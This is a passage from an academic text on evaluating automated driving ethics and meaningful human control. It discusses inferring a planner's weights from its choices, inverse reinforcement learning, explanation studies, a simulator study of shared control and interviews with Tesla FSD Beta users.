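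At the solid line, the weighted-sum planner switches from following to passing when staying behind becomes dangerous, because passing then has the lower total, 123 seconds against 160. A planner that ranks the law first keeps following, however great the harm. The last column is the closest to utilitarianism. A deontologist could accept either ranking, depending on which duty she puts first.

Changing the line without changing the harm the planner expects is difficult. A planner may treat a solid line as evidence of a hidden dip, or of oncoming drivers who don't expect anyone on their side. Its estimate of the harm then rises when the line changes, and it may wait for that reason without giving the law any weight. The tester can reduce this problem by using a long, straight, visibly empty road, and can also read the planner's risk estimates, if it makes any.

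Even a perfect version of the test would identify how the planner decides but could not reveal why someone built it that way. A utilitarian and a strict deontologist might both choose the legal constraint in the first column, so the inspector would have to ask them or read their design documents to tell them apart.

### From choices back to weights

An inspector can also work backwards from a car's choices to the weights that would explain them. Suppose the car minimises a weighted sum in which each unit of harm counts as $a$ seconds and crossing a solid line as $c$ seconds. If it chooses trajectory $T^*$, then for every other candidate $T$,

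$$a\,h(T^*)+c\,x(T^*)+t(T^*)\;\le\; a\,h(T)+c\,x(T)+t(T)$$

where $h$ is the harm, $t$ is the delay, and $x$ is 1 if the trajectory crosses a solid line and 0 otherwise. The choices in the weighted-sum column give these limits (ignoring exact ties):

| Choice | What it implies |
| --- | --- |
| Passes at the broken line | Nothing, since $2a+3<4a+40$ for any positive $a$ |
| Follows at the solid line | $c>2a+37$ |
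| Passes at the solid line when staying is dangerous | $c<10a+37$ |
| Passes at the broken line when passing is riskier | $a<18.5$ |
| Follows at the broken line when passing is dangerous | $a>6.2$ |

A region of weights satisfies all five. A car with $a=7$ and $c=60$ makes the same choices as one with $a=18$ and $c=200$, although the second has more than three times the penalty for crossing. Their choices can differ in another scene. If following at the solid line has a harm of 8, the first car passes and the second follows.

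A weighted sum can also produce the same choices as a ranking. With $a=20$ and $c=300$, it makes the same five choices as the planner that puts the law first. To distinguish them, the inspector has to test a scene with more harm. If the harm of following rises to 100, the weighted-sum planner crosses the line and the ranked planner still doesn't. But with a larger penalty, the weighted-sum planner wouldn't cross either, so a finite set of scenes can only show that the penalty is above some value.

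Suryana and colleagues suggest this kind of inverse analysis for their reason scores, but they tested only the forward direction, from weights to trajectories. The small-gap overtake won both with equal weights and with most of the weight on the driver, so an inspector who saw only that overtake could not tell whether the car treats everyone equally or favours its driver.

*Ethics2vec* (2025) proposes a similar method for automatic agents that act continuously. It assumes that the agent's control rule minimises some combination of the criteria people care about, such as a weighted sum of risks, and uses each observed action to narrow the possible weights. This assumption is openly consequentialist. An inspector who applied the method to a car that obeys an absolute duty could still find weights that fit, and she could not tell from the result that the car never makes trade-offs.

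### What more data can and cannot settle

Computer scientists call the general problem inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. The goals take the form of a reward function, a score that the agent tries to make as high as possible. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three reasons why many reward functions fit the same behaviour:

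1. A function that gives every action the same reward makes any behaviour optimal.
2. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number changes nothing.
3. The observed behaviour may simply be best under two quite different functions.

The first two are fairly harmless here, because nobody would seriously propose that a car is indifferent to everything, and using one second of delay as the unit sets the scale. The third is the problem of the broken line, where every planner passes.

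More observations of the same kind don't resolve the ambiguity about which reward function lies behind a behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses what remains ambiguous even with unlimited data, and points out that the ambiguity often doesn't matter. Someone who only wants to reproduce the best behaviour can use any reward function that leads to it. The ambiguity matters more to an inspector, because two reward functions that produce the same behaviour on every tested road may produce different behaviour on the next one. Observing more varied behaviour helps more than collecting more of the same data, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) cites earlier work in which combining behaviour from several tasks reduced the ambiguity.

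The data also have to include the relevant choices. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) fits a planner's weights to 900 recorded moments from ten pairs of drivers. The drivers were nearly always cruising, so the researchers deliberately took a quarter of the moments from very low speeds. Otherwise the fit would have assigned no penalty to standing still. Similarly, recordings of cars that never wait behind cyclists contain little information about how drivers value waiting.

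In that study, the fitted weights scored −3.35, against −3.79 for equal weights and −4.77 for chance. If these are average log-probabilities, as is usual for the method, the fitted model gave the drivers' choices a typical probability of about 3.5%, compared with 2.3% for equal weights and 0.8% for chance. The fitted model still leaves most of what the drivers did unexplained. The researchers also changed several weights by hand, because a fit to single moments can't detect effects that build up over a run, such as a cyclist's unease at having a car behind him.

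An inference about values can also go wrong because it leaves out the driver's actual reason. *SocialTraj* (2025) uses inverse reinforcement learning to recover how a vehicle trades off safety, efficiency and comfort, and so predict where it will go. On those three criteria, a driver who stays behind a cyclist only because of the solid line would probably seem to care a lot about safety.

### Working out a robot's principle from its explanations

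Asking for an explanation might avoid some of this guesswork. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, tested whether people can identify a robot's moral principle from such explanations. Their software builds on Lindner and colleagues' formal principles for judging action plans. When a user asks why the robot did one thing rather than another, the software looks for a plan that includes the alternative, checks both plans against a principle, and reports the difference.

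It also distinguishes sufficient from necessary reasons. Suppose a car crosses a solid line and squeezes a cyclist, and both acts are bad under its principle. Either act is sufficient to make the action plan impermissible, so an explanation that mentions only the line is true. But the plan would be permissible only if the car avoided both acts, and a driver who had heard only about the line wouldn't know that.

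Krarup and colleagues recruited 300 people online and analysed responses from the 245 who finished in 3 to 30 minutes. Everyone read the trolley case with the lever, followed by the robot's verdict and a one- or two-sentence explanation based on a deontological, utilitarian or do-no-harm principle. Half the versions of the explanation covered only pulling the lever, and the other half also covered leaving it alone. Participants then read the footbridge case and rated how likely the robot was to reach each of four verdicts.

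The lever case is well chosen because the deontological and utilitarian robots both permit pulling the lever and differ only in their explanations. The deontological robot explained that pulling a lever is not inherently bad, and the utilitarian robot explained that saving five lives is better than saving one. In the bridge case, people who had read the utilitarian explanation thought the robot much more likely to permit pushing, and less likely to permit refraining, than people who had read the deontological one. Explaining both options instead of one made no statistically significant difference.

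A short explanation can therefore help people tell two principles apart when the verdict alone cannot. But the experiment was an easy test, because the utilitarian explanation is almost a statement of the principle, and the deontological one works only because participants already believe that pushing a man off a bridge is bad in itself. Someone told that a car may follow a cyclist because "following is not inherently bad" would not know whether the car's designers think crossing a solid line is inherently bad.

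Krarup and colleagues' explanations also come directly from the principle used to judge the action plan. When driving models produce text alongside a trajectory, the text may not reflect how the model chose that trajectory, so an inspector would have to check the explanation against the model's behaviour in paired scenes.

### A driving study of meaningful human control

Drivers may also provide evidence, since they can report whether a car did what they wanted. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, combined such reports with measurements of driving. Their 24 participants, aged 23 to 36 and recruited around Delft University of Technology, wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. The simulated car drove at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-lane road and had to use the opposite lane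 to overtake slower vehicles. Participants could steer but not brake.

Each participant drove one manual run, then four runs in each of two modes. In haptic shared control, the driver and the software turn the wheel at the same time, and each can sense the other's force. In traded control, the software steers until the driver applies more than a small force. It then stops steering completely, and gradually resumes once the driver has relaxed for over a second.

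In every automated run, the researchers made the software steer towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect him. The car would hit him unless the driver intervened.

After each run, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10 about control, responsibility, safety, trust, whether they understood the car, whether it understood them, and whether they and the car were working together. At the end, they answered open questions about good and bad moments. The researchers compared the ratings with measures such as reaction time, how hard the driver and software pushed against each other, and the time to collision with the motorcyclist.

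Shared control did better on several measures. Drivers reacted about 1.3 standard deviations faster, needed less peak force, and kept a longer time to collision. They also took over more often. But the study defined takeovers and reactions differently in each mode, which may explain part of these differences. An exploratory analysis suggested that drivers felt more in control, safer and more trusting under shared control. They felt about equally responsible in both modes.

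The links between behaviour and experience were much weaker. George and colleagues predicted 15 links and confirmed one: drivers felt less understood when they and the software pushed against each other more. Drivers who reacted later to the failure felt more in control, which was statistically significant but the opposite of the prediction. With 24 participants, the study could easily have missed smaller effects.

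One explanation is complacency, in which a driver who feels in control pays less attention. George and colleagues think their results count against this, because drivers reacted faster under shared control and also rated their control higher. But this doesn't seem to rule out complacency, because their regression already accounts for the mode and so compares late and early reactions within the same mode. They also suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in control.

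The most important result for the tracking condition is that drivers felt more understood when the wheel resisted them less. The software followed a recorded path with fixed settings, and George and colleagues write that it "never truly 'understands' the driver". A manufacturer could therefore make drivers feel more understood by reducing the wheel's resistance, without making the car respond to any further reason.

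### Tesla drivers who felt safe

An earlier study found a similar gap on real roads. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, reanalysed interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, 99 of which were usable. They searched the transcripts for places where words about braking, accelerating or lanes occurred near words about safety or trust. They then judged whether the car had done what the driver expected. Adding up their counts for the four driving tasks gives:

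| What the driver felt | Car did what the driver expected | Car did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

Feeling unsafe was a reliable sign that the car had not done what the driver expected. Feeling safe was a less reliable sign that it had, because in about a quarter of those reports it had not. Some drivers felt safe because they could easily step in. One kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking. Another braked whenever the car approached a stop sign too fast, and had "never felt unsafe". This second driver's experience also makes it hard to accept Suryana and colleagues' conclusion that failures in dangerous situations *always* made drivers feel unsafe.

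The table probably exaggerates how closely tracking and feeling are related, because the researchers judged both from the same few sentences. A driver explaining why she felt unsafe will naturally describe something the car did wrong.

Some of the 13 exceptions may not be failures either. One driver described the car moving into a lane that didn't look faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later. The move went against the driver's proximal expectation about the lane but served the more distal reason of arriving sooner.

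*Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025), a longer study of the same interviews, also examines tracing, the half of meaningful human control that concerns responsibility. The study found that tracking failed because of technical limits, bad weather and poor roads, and that tracing varied with drivers' confidence and how consistently they followed safety instructions. Suryana adds in his dissertation that drivers felt less responsible and less ready to intervene when a trip seemed low-risk. Drivers may therefore supervise a car less closely when it rarely makes mistakes, even though it still depends on their supervision.

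The 2025 study treats a driver's reasons as expectations, which makes them easier to find in an interview but leaves the study open to Veluwenkamp's objection. One driver in the 2024 study complained that the car limited its acceleration when changing lanes, which was textbook safety but not how people drive. The car may have been right not to meet this driver's expectation. The sample leaned towards enthusiasts, since the researchers recruited through Tesla groups and forums and Tesla had selected the Beta users, partly by their safety scores.

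### Feeling in control, and the people outside

A driver's feeling of control may not match how well the car actually tracks reasons. The feeling depends on what the driver notices during one trip, such as how easily the wheel turns, while tracking depends on how the car would have responded to different reasons, which the driver never sees. When a car stays behind a cyclist, a passenger can't feel whether the solid line is what keeps it there. A passenger asleep in the back has no sense of control, even though the car may be doing very well at tracking her wish to get home safely.

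Suryana concludes that measurements of the car are necessary but not sufficient for evaluating meaningful human control, because they can show whether the car and driver are in conflict but not whether anyone accepts responsibility. Even a driver's acceptance of responsibility can be misleading. George and colleagues told their participants to intervene when the car behaved unsafely, and they worry that such an instruction will make drivers feel responsible even if the system leaves them little chance of preventing a crash.

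Both studies also acknowledge that they asked only drivers. The motorcyclist in the simulator had the most at stake, but he appears in the results only as a time to collision, which had no detectable link to how much control the driver felt. A driver could come very close to hitting him and still rate her control highly. Similarly, a Tesla owner who is happy with an overtake can't report whether it frightened the cyclist.

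Researchers could also ask the cyclist to rate a pass and compare his rating with the driver's. If a wider gap improves his rating and leaves hers unchanged, a car that chooses the wider gap is responding to something other than its driver's comfort. The lawmaker is harder to include because he doesn't experience the pass. Researchers can test whether the car responds to his reasons only by changing the markings.
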